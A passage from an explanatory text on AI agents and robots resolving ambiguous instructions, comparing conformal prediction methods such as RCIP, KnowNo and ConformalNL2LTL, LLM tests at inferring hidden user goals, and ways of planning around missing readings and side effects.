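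The next table compares RCIP with KnowNo, an earlier method based on ordinary conformal prediction. "Help" is the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help.

| Task | Target success | RCIP: success, help | KnowNo: success, help | Success without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passing a person in hallways | 85% | 86%, 27% | 87%, 58% | 59% |
| moving around a house with a person | 85% | 86%, 0% | 88%, 58% | 61% |
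| sorting household objects | 75% | 76%, 87% | 75%, 98% | 58% |
| sorting with two arms | 75% | 75%, 85% | 75%, 93% | 40% |

In the two sorting tasks, the robot had to ask a question almost every time to succeed. In the house, RCIP rarely asked, yet its success rate was 25 points higher than that of a robot that never asked. Lidard and colleagues credit the low help rate to the rescaling and to grouping intentions by action, but they don't fully explain the gap in success. The guarantee covers which action the robot chooses, not whether its arms carry it out. With two arms, the robot chose correctly in 75 per cent of cases but completed only 67 per cent of 30 physical trials.

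#### Translating instructions into formulas

A translator has more chances to make a mistake on a longer instruction. If it builds a formula in ten steps, each independently right 95 per cent of the time, the whole formula is right only about 60 per cent of the time. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates on whole formulas and scores each one by its weakest step.

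One system translates instructions to a robot into temporal logic. At each step, it asks a language model the same question ten times and uses the share of responses that give a particular answer as the model's confidence in that answer. If several answers pass a confidence threshold, the system repeats the process with a second model and keeps only the answers that pass for both. If more than one answer is left, the user chooses.

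The researchers calibrated the system on delivery tasks, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of task, such as greeting people or relaying messages.

| Target | Success, delivery | Formulas needing the user, delivery | Success, unfamiliar | Formulas needing the user, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
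| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On delivery tasks, the system exceeded or came close to each target. A version that always took the most frequent answer reached 87.4 per cent. Without the second model, the user had to help with 30 to 36.5 per cent of formulas.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, so it fails on the unfamiliar tasks. At the 99 per cent target, the system got 15.5 per cent of these formulas wrong but asked for help with only 6 per cent. The number of questions would have given a user little warning that anything had changed.

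### Looking for hidden goals with language models

A designer could also give a language model everything known about the user and ask it what the instruction left out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this on 500 planning problems. The models were given the robot's incomplete goal, the user's mistaken belief about the starting state and the user's plan, and had to list the user's whole goal.

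In a second test, the models first questioned another language model, which knew the goal and played the user. The table shows how often two of the models listed the goal with nothing missing or extra.

| Problems | Gemma-4-26B: before, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B: before, after questions |
|---|---|---|
| stacking blocks | 13%, 42% | 19%, 27% |
| serving snacks | 20%, 18% | 24%, 13% |
| driving deliveries | 31%, 32% | 39%, 31% |
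| planetary rovers | 22%, 21% | 52%, 37% |
| satellites | 4%, 8% | 12%, 11% |

Questions helped a lot with the blocks, but Qwen did worse with them on the other four kinds of problem, even though the simulated user often listed the whole goal in its replies. The simulated user also sometimes made false statements, and the models added unwanted facts more often after reading its replies. The share of Qwen's answers with unwanted facts rose from 11 to 36 per cent.

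None of the models asked a question unless told to. This is weak evidence of how they usually behave, because the prompts in the first test requested a final answer. The models were also small, open, and much less capable than the best available at the time.

The scoring is stricter than a conformant planner needs. An extra fact does no harm if the robot can achieve it along with the rest, as in *Goal Alignment*, but a missing fact can lead to a plan that the user rejects. The share of hidden facts that a model found is more useful for building a candidate set. Qwen's share before any questions ranged from 44 per cent with the blocks to 75 per cent with the rovers.

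### Larger sets leave fewer joint plans

Adding a reading to the set cannot lower the chance that the set contains the true objective, but it can rule out the only joint plan. It cannot create a joint plan where none existed.

Suppose the agent adds readings one at a time, and each new one accounts for half of the probability not yet covered. Suppose also that any two readings are compatible with probability 0.9, independently of the other pairs, and that a joint plan exists whenever every pair is compatible. With *n* readings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a joint plan exists with probability 0.9^(*n*(*n*−1)/2).

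| Readings in the set | True one is included | Joint plan exists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| 6 | 98% | 21% | 20% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, assuming they are independent. With these invented numbers, an agent that cannot ask questions does best with two readings.

Whether the readings conflict matters more than how many there are. The rover problem had 6 × 10²⁰ readings and still had a joint plan, because each reading only required more of the same result. In the project files problem, three readings are enough to rule out a joint plan. If the designer in the conformal example raises the target from 90 to 95 per cent and the threshold falls to 0.18, the set includes R3 (destroy every copy) and there is no longer a joint plan.

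An agent that can ask questions can use a larger set of readings, but a limit on questions brings back the same conflict. When Lidard and colleagues tightened the limits on errors and requests for help together, they reached a point where no setting met both.

### Who decides what is plausible

Conformal prediction covers whichever reading the person who labelled the past cases considered right. In an example from Sundarsingh and colleagues, a robot has to stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4, "while" carrying an item from a house to an office. One formula allows the delivery at any time, and another requires the robot to reach street 4 first. The researchers meant the first, so the second counts as an error in the dataset. Any plan that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, so the robot could satisfy both by going to street 4 before making the delivery. The researchers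 acknowledge that performance may suffer if the user reads instructions differently from the person who supplied the past cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all instructions. If 4 per cent of a company's requests to get rid of files mean R3, a set that always leaves out R3 and is otherwise always right has 96 per cent coverage. That meets a 95 per cent target, even though everyone who means R3 gets the wrong result. A designer could calibrate separately for each group of users, but would need enough past cases from each.

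In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) instead judge an agent's behaviour by whether it seems reasonable to observers. In one scenario, an unmanned naval ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. Under a policy that weighs the rescue against the fuel needed to get home, the ship sometimes turns back even after it has found the sailor. Jones and colleagues argue that people see rescue as a duty once the person is in sight. A policy that lets the ship abandon the search, but never a sailor it has spotted, did nearly as well in 1,000 simulated runs.

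A planner has to treat "return to base, unless you have seen the sailor" as a separate reading, which it can represent only if its model records whether the ship has seen anyone. Jones and colleagues did not ask any observers. They consider the relevant information obvious in scenarios as simple as theirs, which is plausible for a drowning sailor but much less so for old project files.

In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can protect only one, but its standing order does not say which. Jones and colleagues compare three rules: go to the nearest ship, to the one with the highest ransom value, or to the one where intervening should save the most ransom. The third rule did best, but they scored all three by ransom saved. A commander who cared most about the crews might have scored them differently.

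Observers can supply norms that a user takes for granted, but they may not know about the user's private commitments, such as a promise to a client never to copy the files elsewhere. The user's account should therefore count for more when the outcome mainly affects the user. When an action puts other people at risk, the user should not decide alone.

### Can an agent plan for "anything else"?

One way to guard against a missing reading is to add "anything else" to the list. Taken literally, this makes conformant planning impossible. For every outcome, some conceivable goal rules it out, so no plan, including doing nothing, satisfies every goal.

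The agent can still assign a probability *u* to the correct reading not being on its list. A plan that satisfies every listed reading is then acceptable with probability at least 1 − *u*. This keeps the agent from treating such a plan as certain to be acceptable, but gives it no basis for deciding what to do differently.

"Anything else" is more useful as an answer than as a goal. One of RCIP's prompts lets the model choose "an option not listed here", which gets 0.03 when a toy replaces the carrot. In ConformalNL2LTL, the user can stop the translation if the right answer is missing. The agent then achieves nothing, but it doesn't act on a formula the user knows is wrong.

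A general question at the end, such as "Is that all?", is less likely to help. *Goal Alignment* argues that people would never think to say that tea needs water, because they cannot imagine making it any other way. They could easily answer "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" For the project files, "Would you mind if the edit history disappeared?" is better than "Anything else?", if someone has put edit history in the model.

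If nobody has, the agent can show the user several complete plans. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that a user may know about effects that the model leaves out, and can avoid them by picking another plan. A user who sees the plan "archive, delete" may remember what archiving does to the edit history. This takes effort, and it works only if the user knows about the effect and one of the other plans avoids it.

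Changing as few facts as possible would not save the edit history, because the planner cannot count a loss that its model leaves out. The same paper suggests watching for side effects while the agent carries out its plan. If unpublishing the folder breaks a web page, the agent could then fix the page by reopening the folder, if reopening is possible. Watching would come too late to save the edit history, which archiving would already have erased.
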